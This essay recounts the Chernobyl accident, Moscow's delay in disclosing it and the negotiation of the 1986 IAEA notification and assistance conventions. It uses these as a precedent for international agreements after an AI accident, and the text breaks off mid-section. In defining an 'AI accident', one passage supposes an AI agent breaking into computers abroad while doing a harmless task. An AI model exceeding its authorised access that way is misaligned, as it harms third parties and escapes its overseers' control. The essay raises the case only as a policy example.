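# Chernobyl, the 1986 nuclear accident conventions, and fast agreements after an AI accident

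## The accident, the agency and the two treaties

In the early hours of 26 April 1986, an explosion destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Exactly five months later, governments from both sides of the Cold War adopted two treaties in Vienna under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (the Notification Convention) commits states to warn each other of accidents whose fallout may cross a border. The other treaty, known as the Assistance Convention, covers emergency help after a nuclear accident or another radiation emergency. Both are still in force. Governments have since begun to promise warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) too. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a direct line for serious AI incidents.

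### The accident

Reactor 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to slow its neutrons and ordinary water to carry off its heat. On 25 April the staff began to shut it down for maintenance. They also planned to test whether the plant's own equipment could keep the cooling system running after a loss of the main electricity supply until the emergency diesels started. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2022), part of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the people running the test treated it as a non-nuclear matter and did not coordinate it properly with those responsible for the reactor's safety. The reactor's design left little margin for error. In the state the reactor had reached, more steam in the cooling water raised the power, which in turn produced more steam. The emergency shutdown rods could also briefly raise the power in the lower part of the core as they entered.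 The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) says that the attempt to shut the reactor down may well have been the decisive factor. At 1:23 a.m. the next day, the power surged and explosions wrecked the reactor, whose enclosure could withstand the steam from only two burst fuel channels. The graphite then burned, and for ten days the fire carried radioactive material about a kilometre up while the wind kept changing direction. Plumes crossed much of Europe, and instruments detected traces as far away as Japan and Canada. Rain brought the material down in patches, some of them far from Ukraine.

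The worst of the harm fell near the plant. The Nuclear Energy Agency counts 31 deaths and about 140 cases of radiation sickness, all among plant staff and emergency workers. It also reports a real rise in thyroid cancer among people exposed as children in the contaminated regions. Outside the Soviet Union, even the more exposed parts of Europe received doses of only 1 or 2 millisieverts, roughly what a person gets from natural sources in a year or less. Foreign governments were short of information. The Soviet government published its first brief notice on 28 April, after Scandinavian countries had already raised the alarm, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA's *Chernobyl Nuclear Disaster Reaches 40-Year Mark* (2026). Most foreign governments had no plans for an accident on this scale and improvised under heavy public pressure. Some just took more measurements, while others restricted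 the sale of food, and people living near a border could see the authorities on the other side responding differently.

### The IAEA in 1986

The IAEA grew out of a speech that President Eisenhower gave to the United Nations in 1953. Its founding treaty, the Statute, entered into force on 29 July 1957. According to the text printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), the agency's first objective is to speed up and increase atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity". The second is to ensure, as far as it can, that its help does not serve military ends. Its inspectors therefore checked that nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, not whether reactors were safe. The Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Post-Mortem*, a comment published while experts were meeting in Vienna in August 1986, complained that the agency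 had spent thirty years promoting nuclear power and guarding against its diversion to weapons, and said it needed to pay far more attention to safety.

Both superpowers were members of the IAEA, and both had many reactors to worry about. Of the 397 power reactors working at the end of 1986, the United States had 99 and the Soviet Union 50, according to the IAEA's *The Annual Report for 1986* (1987). The agency's staff included citizens of both countries. When Hans Blix, the Director General, flew to Moscow on 5 May to discuss the accident, he took a Soviet and an American senior official with him, as BTA reported at the time. On the afternoon of 1 October 1986, a Soviet vice-president opened a sitting of the General Conference, the assembly of all member states, and an American took over the chair later in the same sitting, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Eighty-Eighth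 Plenary Meeting* (1987). These small courtesies prove little about trust, but they do show that in the spring of 1986 the two blocs already had a place to negotiate about nuclear accidents and didn't have to argue over who would get a seat.

On reactor safety, though, the agency could do little more than advise. David Fischer, who helped negotiate the Statute and then worked at the IAEA for more than two decades, describes in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* how its early powers weakened. The Statute gave the agency the right to require safety measures and send inspectors to check them, but only in projects covered by its own arrangements with a state. In 1960 the Board of Governors, the smaller group of member states that directs the agency's work, authorised up to two safety inspections a year at any operation the agency assisted. A few took place in the early 1960s,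 but the agency never formally appointed a safety inspector. In 1976 the Board replaced routine inspections with advisory missions, which required the state's agreement.

The agency's written standards were not binding either. When it launched a large programme of safety codes for power reactors in 1974, the Board decided that they would be recommendations, and members reached the same conclusion when they reconsidered in the 1980s. A state that designed, built and ran its own reactors, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl, was therefore free to keep the IAEA away from them, and the agency could not compel it to report an explosion.

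After the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted on 28 March 1979, Blix's predecessor, Sigvard Eklund, recommended two international conventions, one on prompt notification of a nuclear accident and one on mutual assistance. The two treaties of 1986 cover these same subjects. The Board rejected his recommendation because it thought clear guidelines would be enough. Fischer cites Tadeusz Wojcik, a former senior official of the agency, who judged that the two days of silence after Chernobyl proved the Board wrong.

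This earlier refusal suggests that a disaster may not be enough to produce a treaty. Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the agency at a distance while things went well and gave it more to do after they went badly. Yet after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in the country with the most reactors, governments settled for guidelines. That accident released nothing significant beyond the plant's containment and injured nobody, so no other state had a grievance. This is probably the main difference from 1986, but two cases are too few to settle the matter. By 1986 governments had also seen the guidelines fail, which may have moved some of them as much as the fallout did.

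Chernobyl did not turn the IAEA into a safety regulator either. The special session of the General Conference that adopted the two conventions also agreed that each country is responsible for the safety of its own nuclear activities and that the agency's role is to encourage cooperation. Governments accepted a duty to tell others about certain accidents but kept control of their reactors.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

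A treaty goes through several steps before it binds anyone, and accounts of the 1986 conventions often fail to distinguish them. *Adoption* settles the text. The General Conference adopted both conventions at its session of 24–26 September 1986, but this created no obligation for any state. A government's *signature* usually signals that it intends to join. *Ratification* is the formal act by which a signatory consents to the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. States that never signed can join by *accession*, which has the same effect. *Entry into force* is the date from which the treaty binds the states that have accepted it.

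The Notification Convention could enter into force thirty days after only three states had consented to it, according to the introductory note to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, shows that Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented on the first day, 26 September, by signature alone, without needing to ratify. Czechoslovakia belonged to the Warsaw Pact, and Denmark and Norway belonged to NATO. The convention entered into force on 27 October 1986, six months and a day after the explosion.

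It was in force for very few states, however. Each of the others had to give its own consent, and some took many years. Belgium, which had eight power reactors, signed on the first day and ratified in January 1999. Niger and Zimbabwe signed the same day and took until 2021 to ratify. Afghanistan, Sudan and the Holy See also signed that day but have never ratified. A government can bridge such a gap by *provisional application*, which means undertaking to act on the treaty before being formally bound by it. West Germany did this from the day it signed, three years before it ratified. The dates for the states that matter most are therefore a better measure of how fast a treaty really worked than the date it entered into force, which may depend on three small states.

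States can also accept a treaty in part by making a *reservation*, a statement on joining that excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. Under the Notification Convention, disputes can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but the convention expressly allows parties to opt out of this procedure. China, France, India, Israel and many others did so. Verdragenbank also has the declaration of the Byelorussian Soviet republic, which insisted that a dispute could go to a court or an arbitrator only if every party to it agreed, case by case. These states must still warn their neighbours, but if they fail to, the neighbours cannot use the convention to take them to court against their will. Rivals drafting an agreement in a hurry give up little by allowing this opt-out, and it probably made joining easier.

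### The two conventions in brief

The Notification Convention sets up a warning system for nuclear accidents that could send radioactive material into another country in amounts that matter for safety there. A party that has such an accident must notify the countries the accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA.

The Assistance Convention gives states a framework for getting prompt help from one another and from the IAEA in a nuclear accident or other radiological emergency. A party that receives a request must quickly decide whether it can help and tell the requesting state, but it has no duty to send anything.

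The IAEA refers to the pair as its "emergency" conventions. The current totals come from two status lists, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* and the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*:

| | Notification Convention | Assistance Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 26 September 1986 | 26 September 1986 |
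| Entry into force | 27 October 1986 | 26 February 1987 |
| Parties | 136 | 131 |
| States among them | 132 | 127 |
| International organisations among them | 4 | 4 |

The four organisations are Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Some sources still give lower totals because states keep joining. Uzbekistan became a party to the Notification Convention in May 2025, and Kyrgyzstan followed on 17 October. For a warning system, covering the places where an accident could start matters more than the total, and this coverage is good. The Nuclear Energy Agency marks 31 of the parties as having at least one working nuclear power plant, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan. The same 31 have joined the Assistance Convention.

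### AI incidents, AI accidents and the question for AI

An *AI incident* is an event of any size in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, harm. An *AI accident* is an unintended AI incident serious enough to concern governments. If a chatbot gives one patient the wrong dose of a medicine, that is an AI incident. If criminals use an AI system to shut down a hospital's computers, that is also an AI incident, and it may be serious, but it is not an accident because they intended it. If an AI agent broke into computers in another country while carrying out a harmless task, that could be an AI accident, depending on the damage and on how the two governments saw it.

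That last condition is vague, which will make a rule hard to draft. The Notification Convention is also somewhat vague, since somebody must judge when a release matters for safety in another state. But neighbouring countries can measure radiation for themselves, as Sweden did when its instruments detected Chernobyl's fallout without any help from Moscow. An AI accident may leave nothing as easy to detect from outside, and the first to know of it may well be a company, which treaties between states don't bind directly.

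Could a serious AI accident lead rival governments to make binding promises of warning and help within months? Three Mile Island shows that a bad scare alone is not enough. In 1986, the accident reached other countries' soil, but governments also had an agency to which both blocs already belonged and a proposal that its Board had considered and rejected seven years earlier. The precedent is much more useful for AI if the accident was the main reason for the agreements than if the agency and the old proposal were.

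## Disclosing the accident: what Moscow knew and when it told other countries

The Soviet government told the world about Chernobyl at 9 p.m. Moscow time on Monday 28 April 1986, almost 68 hours after the explosion. By then Swedish scientists had worked out that the fallout on their country came from a reactor somewhere in the western Soviet Union. Documents that have come out of Soviet archives since 1991 show a lot about what the leadership knew and when, although most records of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, remain closed.

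### The first reports to Moscow

For the first day, Moscow relied mainly on the plant's managers, who maintained that the reactor was intact. On the morning of 26 April the director, Bryukhanov (1986), reported to his superiors in *On the Accident at V. I. Lenin Chernobyl NPP* that a roof had collapsed, there was a fire and one person had died. He described the situation as normal in Pripyat, the town built for the plant's workers, and put the radiation close to the accident at up to 1,000 microroentgens a second, or 3.6 roentgens an hour. Two days later the Politburo heard a figure of 1,000 roentgens near the reactor, presumably per hour, almost 280 times as much. The Polish historian Dworaczek (2020), in *Władze Związku Sowieckiego wobec katastrofy czarnobylskiej*, attributes the low figures to the managers' instruments, whose scales did not go high enough.

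The first deputy minister of power gave a similar account in *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS* (Makukhin, 1986). He told the party's Central Committee on 26 April that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 a.m., that staff were cooling the core, and that the health ministry saw no need to evacuate the town. Someone wrote Gorbachev's name on the report by hand.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had heard about the accident by then. According to *From the Diary of Vitaly I Vorotnikov* (1995), a party official phoned Vladimir Dolgikh, the Central Committee secretary responsible for energy, during the night. The official passed on the director's report that the reactor was apparently undamaged, and Dolgikh informed Gorbachev and the prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov. Dworaczek writes that Ryzhkov first heard at 6 a.m. Gorbachev called a special Politburo meeting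 but set it for Monday, two days away. The government also appointed a commission under Boris Shcherbina, a deputy prime minister. Its first experts flew out at 9 a.m., and Shcherbina, who had been in Siberia, arrived late that night.

The commission soon learned that the reassuring account was wrong. Some members flew over the reactor in a helicopter and saw the destruction. General Vladimir Pikalov, who commanded the army's chemical troops, drove to the plant and measured the radiation himself. According to Dworaczek, the commission reported these findings to Moscow at about 7 a.m. on 27 April. According to Vorotnikov, the leadership learned of the damaged reactor somewhat earlier, during the night.

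Shcherbina decided to evacuate Pripyat, and Ryzhkov approved. The buses were ready because the Ukrainian government had issued a secret order at 8 p.m. the evening before, according to documents that Higginbotham collected for his history of the disaster and discusses in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*. More than 44,000 people left within a few hours on the afternoon of 27 April, after about 36 hours next to a burning reactor.

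Early that afternoon, the Central Committee received a report from Yuri Izrael, the head of the state weather and environment service. Izrael wrote that the wind had spread radioactive material in every direction and predicted that other countries would detect it. Dworaczek concludes that after this, the leadership could no longer treat the accident as minor. Yet Moscow seems to have warned no foreign government that day.

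### Sweden detects the fallout

Accounts disagree about when Sweden first detected Chernobyl's fallout, partly because its instruments recorded the radiation a day before anybody noticed. The best source is *Chernobyl* (1986), published that August by the responsible authority, the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection. The institute had 25 permanent stations measuring gamma radiation, a network dating from the years of open-air nuclear weapons tests. The level began to rise at some of them on Sunday 27 April, but staff only started to collect the readings systematically on the morning of Monday 28 April. *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* (Christensen, 1986) quotes a Swedish official as saying that Finland had found even higher levels on the Sunday.

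The discovery came at the Forsmark nuclear power plant, about 100 km north of Stockholm, when workers' contaminated shoes set off radiation monitors. The Kyiv Post puts the alarm just before 7 a.m., while *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986) puts it at 9 a.m. The earlier time is better supported. A log of the day on the website of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, also starts with an alarm at 9:00, but it equates 14:00 with noon in Sweden, so it seems to use Moscow time, two hours ahead. That would put the alarm at 7:00 in Sweden. In the log, Forsmark informed the authorities at 12:15, which would be 10:15 in Sweden and fits the institute's statement that it heard at around 10:00. *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident* (Snihs, 1986), from that autumn, describes the workers as arriving, which also fits the earlier time, although the institute's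 August report describes them as leaving.

Forsmark's managers suspected their own plant. They sent about 700 people away and prepared to shut down a reactor, while staff checked the buildings and the inside of the chimney.

Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters to verify bans on nuclear tests, traced the radioactivity to the Soviet Union. Its staff heard about Forsmark at 12:15 and immediately analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The proportions of the different radioactive substances on it showed that they came from a reactor accident. Calculations that Sweden's weather service supplied every morning showed that the air over Stockholm had come from the direction of Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. This ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, one of them Chernobyl. The radiation authority had the result at around 1 p.m.,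 six hours before the Soviet announcement.

Swedish diplomats in Moscow started asking questions. Schmemann reported in the New York Times article *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* that one of them telephoned the state committee for atomic energy, the power ministry and the committee for nuclear safety. All three said they had no explanation. Christer Persson, a Swedish meteorologist who had traced the air's path on his own initiative, told the Kyiv Post in 2026 that the denials made him doubt his calculation and fear that he had set off a political crisis.

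Sweden then threatened to take the matter to the IAEA, according to *Chornobyl*, a fortieth-anniversary article by the Ukrainian state news agency Ukrinform. The Swedish energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, said that whoever was responsible was ignoring international agreements on warning about accidents. At the time, the IAEA had only guidelines on such warnings.

### The Politburo meeting and the statement of 28 April

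The Politburo met the same day. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, has a translation of the working notes, *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo April 28 1986* (1986). The notes don't include a start time, but Dolgikh quoted radiation readings from 9 a.m., so the meeting began after that.

Dolgikh told his colleagues that reactor 4 was lost, that one man was dead and another missing, and that 130 people had radiation poisoning. He said the radioactive cloud had spread 60 km. Ryzhkov added that it had reached Vilnius the day before, at high altitude. Vilnius is nearly 500 km north-west of Chernobyl, towards Sweden.

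Gorbachev asked what they should do with the information. Dolgikh replied that they had to finish containing the source of the radiation. Gorbachev said they should put out a statement quickly. Yegor Ligachev, Alexander Yakovlev, Geidar Aliev and Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, supported him. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in Washington for more than twenty years, pointed out that the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". He also suggested giving special information to friendly countries because they bought Soviet nuclear equipment. Gorbachev answered that the Soviet public should hear first.

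The Politburo resolved to prepare an announcement for the press. Nobody in the notes opposed a statement, but nobody proposed warning the countries downwind or mentioned Sweden.

A newsreader read the resulting statement on the 9 p.m. television news, and TASS, the state news agency, distributed it. The statement consisted of four short sentences: an accident had occurred at Chernobyl and damaged a reactor, measures were under way, those affected were receiving aid, and the government had set up a commission. It omitted the date of the explosion, the evacuation of a whole town and the release of radioactive material, all of which the Politburo knew. TASS followed it with a dispatch about nuclear mishaps in the United States.

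With the Swedish times converted to Moscow time, the sequence looks like this:

| Moscow time | Hours after the explosion | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April, about 06:00 | 5 | Ryzhkov hears of the accident | Dworaczek |
| 26 April, 20:00 | 19 | Ukrainian government secretly orders buses for Pripyat | Higginbotham |
| 27 April, about 07:00 | 30 | Commission tells Moscow how serious the accident is | Dworaczek |
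| 27 April, early afternoon | 36 | Evacuation begins; Izrael predicts detection abroad | Dworaczek |
| 28 April, about 09:00 | 56 | Alarm at Forsmark | Kyiv Post |
| 28 April, about 15:00 | 62 | Swedish scientists trace the release to the Soviet Union | Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection |
| 28 April, 21:00 | 68 | Soviet announcement | Schmemann |

### From the announcement to Gorbachev's address

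The CIA learned of the accident on 28 April, first from Sweden and then from the Soviet announcement, according to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), an edited collection of documents on the disaster. A Soviet diplomat brought the American government a message on the afternoon of 29 April. The National Security Archive's *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes* (1986) record that, at that day's session, the physicist Anatoly Aleksandrov called the accident the biggest ever and warned that melting fuel could reach the water under the reactor and cause another catastrophe.

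On 30 April the White House called on Moscow to meet its international obligations to inform others, BTA reported at the time. The next day the White House complained, in a statement held by the Reagan Library (1986), that the Soviet authorities were still keeping a "close hold" on information and that it had no firm official casualty figures.

Foreign accounts of the death toll relied on guesses. An American reporter in Moscow wrote that about 2,000 people had died, based on a conversation with one woman in Kyiv, and newspapers around the world printed it. American intelligence analysts did little better, dismissing the official death toll of two as "preposterous", according to the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), an earlier volume of the same collection. Two was the correct number for the first day, but the Soviet government had just hidden the accident for nearly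 three days, so its rivals had little reason to believe its figures.

Moscow then opened up in stages. At a foreign ministry press conference on 6 May, Shcherbina admitted that the authorities had evacuated people late because they had underestimated the radiation. Soviet and Eastern bloc journalists could ask questions on the spot, while Western ones had to submit theirs in writing beforehand. Hans Blix, the IAEA's director, reached Kyiv on 8 May, within two weeks of the explosion, with Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Western reporters could hardly get into Ukraine at the time. A Kyiv newspaper reported Blix's visit the next day.

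Gorbachev himself said nothing in public about the accident until 14 May, eighteen days after the explosion. In a televised address that day, he said the worst was over and attacked Western reports as propaganda. A few of those reports deserved the criticism, though Soviet silence had done much to produce them.

### What the Politburo heard in July and what the experts heard in Vienna

On 3 July, Shcherbina presented his commission's findings to the Politburo. He blamed the plant's staff first, as the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986) shows. But he also said that design flaws had turned their mistakes into the worst accident in the history of nuclear power.

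He listed specific flaws. Steam in the core tended to raise the power twice as strongly as the designers had projected, and the control rods could make this worse as they entered. Operators received information about the rods only every five to seven minutes, although they sometimes had to act within seconds. No automatic system shut the reactor down when its power fell too low to be safe. A group of experts had told the commission that the RBMK was incompatible with modern safety requirements and that an international inspection would get it "ostracized".

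Others at the meeting had known some of this for years. Valery Legasov, deputy director of the institute that had advised on the reactor, said that specialists had been aware of its weak spot for fifteen years. More of the argument appears in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (Chernyaev, 1986), which Gorbachev's aide wrote for him. When one member asked Gennady Shasharin, a senior official at the power ministry, whether he had known that the reactor was unreliable, he answered, "Yes but you will not find it in the papers". The power minister, Anatoly Mayorets, said that similar accidents had happened at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and at Chernobyl itself in 1982, and that nobody had studied either.

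Mayorets also said foreign publications made it obvious that experts abroad had already modelled the accident, and he asked whether the Soviet Union should now "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev said no. He wanted to inform the agency, the socialist countries and the world public honestly, partly on moral grounds and partly because the West already knew the facts, so secrecy would only hurt the Soviet Union. He also told his colleagues not to rush to publish anything about the session.

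Officials were less open than he had asked for. Within days, they circulated a list of 26 subjects related to the accident that were to stay classified. The Crises Research Project's *Chernobyl Nuclear Accident*, a collection of documents from California State University, Los Angeles, dates the list to 8 July. The first item was information revealing the accident's true causes. On 24 July a foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that badly prepared experiments had caused the disaster, according to the Associated Press (1986).

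Experts from East and West reviewed the accident at the IAEA in Vienna on 25–29 August, a month before governments adopted the two conventions there. According to the Crises Research Project's timeline, the scientists blamed human error, a poor safety culture and flaws in the Soviet design. The list of secrets thus did not prevent them from discussing the design, and the Soviet Union told foreigners far more about this accident than about any earlier one.

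The control rods are the clearest case of the Politburo hearing something that the outside world properly learned only later. Shcherbina described the underlying property of the rods in July 1986. The IAEA's conclusion about the attempted shutdown dates from 1992, when the agency revised its first account of the accident. Moscow had an obvious motive for playing the problem down. About 40 per cent of Soviet nuclear plants used reactors of this type, and Dolgikh told the Politburo that the rebuilding needed to make one safe would make it uneconomic. If staff had caused the accident, the other reactors could keep running with better discipline and some modifications.

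### Secrecy or bad information

The silence of 26–28 April has two common explanations. One is that the Soviet leadership set out to hide the accident. Alla Yaroshinskaya argues in the National Security Archive's collection that the authorities classified everything from the beginning. She was a journalist who sat in the Soviet parliament, and in 1991 she copied the secret protocols of the Politburo's Chernobyl group.

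Her strongest evidence comes from the following weeks. The protocols for 8 May record that the health ministry had raised the permitted radiation exposure for the population tenfold. Soon afterwards, she writes, hospitals began to discharge patients en masse. Higginbotham adds that a coded telegram of 21 May instructed Ukrainian doctors to record a vague nervous complaint, with no mention of radiation, for exposed patients who did not have acute radiation sickness.

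Files reported at the fortieth anniversary support this. Lauren Cassidy spent three years reading the files of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In The New Daily's *Four decades after Chernobyl, secret files reveal extent of Soviet misinformation*, she writes that both the Stasi and the KGB knew how devastating the explosion was, that only the very top officials saw the figures, and that both services worried mainly about their countries' reputations. She quotes a record of a Politburo meeting at which Ryzhkov suggested three different press releases, one each for the Soviet people, the allied states and the West. This is good evidence of how officials managed the story, but much weaker evidence about the first two days, when the question was whether to say anything at all.

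Dworaczek, who offers the main alternative, objects to explaining everything by saying that "the Russians wanted to hide it". He shows from Central Committee files that on the morning of 26 April the leaders had reports that gave them every reason to stay calm. The system also made it hard for better information to get through. Vladimir Gubarev, a journalist at *Pravda* who visited the site, told the Central Committee that the radiation in Pripyat was evident within an hour, but that local authorities were paralysed without orders from Moscow. At the July meeting Izrael said that his service had reported to the Ukrainian government by 11:20 a.m. on the first day. The party leader of Belarus, where much of the fallout landed, replied that his republic had never received the information.

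I̶t is possible to divide the 68 hours between the two explanations, at least roughly.

Poor information explains the first 30 hours of Moscow's delay well, up to the commission's report on the morning of 27 April. It can't explain the other 38, especially the 30 or so after Izrael warned that other countries would detect the fallout. In May 1986 an engineer from the institute that designed the reactor told reporters that the commission had been at work on the day of the accident. The Associated Press article *Inquiry Set Up on Day of Blast, Soviet Declares* noted that this seemed to contradict the claim that Moscow had lacked reliable reports for two days. The documents suggest that Moscow lacked them only on the first day.

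The answers that the Swedish diplomat received on 28 April fit this reading. He telephoned three bodies, including the power ministry, whose first deputy minister had reported the explosion to the Central Committee two days earlier. Whoever answered there may honestly have known nothing, because the leadership had limited who was told. Chebrikov told the Politburo on the day of the call that only a small circle of people knew about the accident.

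Secrecy also caused some of the bad information. Bryukhanov told the Politburo in July that he and his colleagues had not known about the similar accident at Leningrad in 1975. If they had known, they might have taken the first signs of a destroyed reactor more seriously, though this is a guess.

Fear of giving rivals an advantage probably mattered too, and it had some basis. In a telegram of 3 May, reprinted by the Crises Research Project, the US State Department set out a strategy for the response and wrote, "We can benefit from these Soviet difficulties". It advised caution only so that the United States would not seem to be exploiting the disaster.

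### What other countries could measure

According to Ukrinform, Sweden's threat to go to the IAEA forced the announcement. This is a little too simple. The Politburo's notes show that Gorbachev and his colleagues agreed on a statement without mentioning Sweden, possibly before the first Swedish call. But they expected foreigners to find out. Izrael had said so in writing, and Dobrynin said so at the meeting. In July, Gorbachev asked why Moscow had first heard about the cloud from the Swedes. The question was strange, since he had already heard Ryzhkov describe the cloud over Vilnius, but it shows how much the Swedish discovery had stung.

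In 1982 a fire burned out the turbine hall of the Armenian nuclear plant, and a burst of steam later killed fourteen workers at the Balakovo plant on the Volga. According to Ukrinform, the Soviet press carried only perfunctory notices of these earlier accidents, and the public had to rely on rumour. Neither accident seems to have released anything that instruments in other countries could detect. Gorbachev's policy of greater openness may partly explain why Moscow disclosed more in 1986, but Moscow had announced nothing about Chernobyl before the fallout reached Scandinavia.

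Other governments could learn only part of what had happened on their own. A filter in Stockholm could show that a reactor had broken open, and the wind could narrow the search to five sites. American satellites photographed the wreckage on 29 April. But to learn how many people had died and how the control rods behaved as they entered the core, other governments had to rely on what Moscow chose to tell them.

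## Negotiating two treaties in five months

When Gorbachev first spoke publicly about Chernobyl on 14 May, other governments were already planning a treaty that would require countries to report nuclear accidents sooner. At a meeting in Tokyo early that month, the leaders of the large Western economies and Japan had recommended a convention on reporting nuclear emergencies, according to Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament. Australia had proposed two agreements, one on notification and one on emergency help. West Germany was urging the IAEA to call special sessions of its Board and its General Conference.

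In his address, Gorbachev proposed a system for notifying other countries of reactor accidents, arrangements for helping after one, a special conference in Vienna and a stronger IAEA, according to a cable from American diplomats in Moscow (Reagan Library, *Gorbachev Speeches*, 1986). The White House objected to his attacks on the West but said that his suggestions deserved "the most serious consideration" (Reagan Library, 1986). It also backed prompt reporting of accidents, which both superpowers had now publicly supported.

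### The timetable

The dates of the formal steps up to September come mostly from the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), the report that the Board sent to the General Conference with the draft treaties. If the explosion is day 0, the negotiation ran as follows:

| Date | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 May 1986 | 18 | Gorbachev proposes a notification system and a conference |
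| 21 May | 25 | The Board decides to convene government experts to draft the agreements |
| 21 July | 86 | The experts start work in Vienna |
| 15 August | 111 | They approve both texts by consensus |
| 22 September | 149 | The Board commends the texts to member states |
| 24–26 September | 151–153 | The General Conference meets and adopts them |
| 27 October | 184 | The Notification Convention enters into force |
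| 26 February 1987 | 306 | The Assistance Convention enters into force |

Delegates spent only 26 of the first 153 days drafting together. The longest gap was the 61 days between the Board's decision and the experts' first meeting, which gave the IAEA's secretariat time to prepare working drafts.

The experts finished drafting the treaties ten days before Soviet specialists began explaining to foreign colleagues in Vienna why the reactor had exploded. Working without that explanation probably did little harm, because neighbours need a warning whether the operators or the control rods were at fault. Rules on reactor design would have had to wait for the explanation.

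The hard bargaining was over by September, and speakers at the special session expressed relief and some embarrassment. According to IAEA records, Hungary's delegate found it sad that governments had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus. At another meeting that week, the records show, Belgium's delegate suggested that the conventions could serve as a model for the chemical industry.

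### What the drafters started from

After the Board rejected Eklund's two conventions in favour of guidelines, governments took years to write the guidelines. The United States made a proposal in 1981. In February 1982 the Board asked for a group of experts, which met that summer and recommended a standard set of terms for emergency help. Another group wrote the terms in April 1983, and the IAEA published them the following January as *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (INFCIRC/310, 1984). Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union and the United States, met in May 1984 to work on warnings. The IAEA published the resulting *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (INFCIRC/321, 1985) almost six years after Three Mile Island.

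Neither document was binding. The experts meant them as models for agreements between neighbouring countries, and they designed the assistance terms so that two governments could also adopt them on the spot during an emergency. Some governments were already negotiating such agreements. Austria had been trying for years to conclude one with each of its neighbours, to form what its expert called a kind of safety zone around the country.

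In 1986 the guidelines saved the drafters a great deal of work. The 1985 text already contained the core of the *trigger*, the condition that obliges a state to report: a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". It also had contact offices available around the clock and most of the list of facts that a warning should contain. The assistance guidelines had a provision on nearly every subject that the Assistance Convention covers, from the command of foreign teams to the return of their equipment. The drafters did change some of the terms:

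| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical test for warning a neighbour | Warn when a plant's emergency plan alerts the authorities outside it and the planning zone crosses the border | No such test |
| Joint emergency plans and exercises | Recommended | Left to optional agreements between states |
| Cost of help | The requesting state pays unless the two agree otherwise | The helper may offer free help, and must consider the needs of developing countries when deciding |
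| Claims against helpers | The requesting state deals with them | The same, except for wilful misconduct, and states may opt out |
| Unresolved disputes | Arbitration if one side asks for it | Arbitration or the International Court of Justice, and states may opt out |

Argentina's expert complained that the Notification Convention had left out much of the 1985 guidelines, in particular the chapters on reportable events and joint planning. The complaint was fair, because the experts of 1984 had tied the warning to something a plant's staff would do anyway in an emergency, whereas the convention relies on a government's judgement.

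The secretariat titled its working drafts "agreements" rather than "conventions", as a later IAEA collection shows. At the experts' last meeting, Chile's expert said that the final versions were more comprehensive than these drafts and took better account of what delegations wanted. Argentina's expert described two losses. A good-faith clause would have had governments use the information they received to protect people's health, not for political or commercial ends, but delegates had turned it into a clause on confidentiality. They had also left out an article requiring affected countries to send their own contamination measurements to the IAEA for others to use, arguing that two sets of information about one accident might overlap.

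That article should have fared better, because the first useful information about Chernobyl in April 1986 came from Swedish instruments. The convention as adopted requires only the country that has the accident to report it.

### What governments wanted

Experts from 62 states and representatives of ten international organisations took part in the drafting. Ambassador van Gorkom of the Netherlands chaired the meeting, with deputies from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany. Three working groups dealt with the articles. The meeting approved its texts by consensus, so a single government could have delayed them.

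The Soviet Union had set out its aims on 31 May. In *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev, General Secretary of the Central Committee*, Gorbachev (1986) told Blix that a notification system had to come first, together with a way of providing help quickly. He left open whether this required one convention or several, and he agreed with governments that wanted a provisional warning system as early as June. He also asked for more money for the IAEA, an emergency fund, action against nuclear terrorism, a new generation of safer reactors and an end to nuclear tests. Margaret Thatcher received nearly the same text, *Message of the General Secretary of the CPSU Central Committee* (Gorbachyov, 1986).

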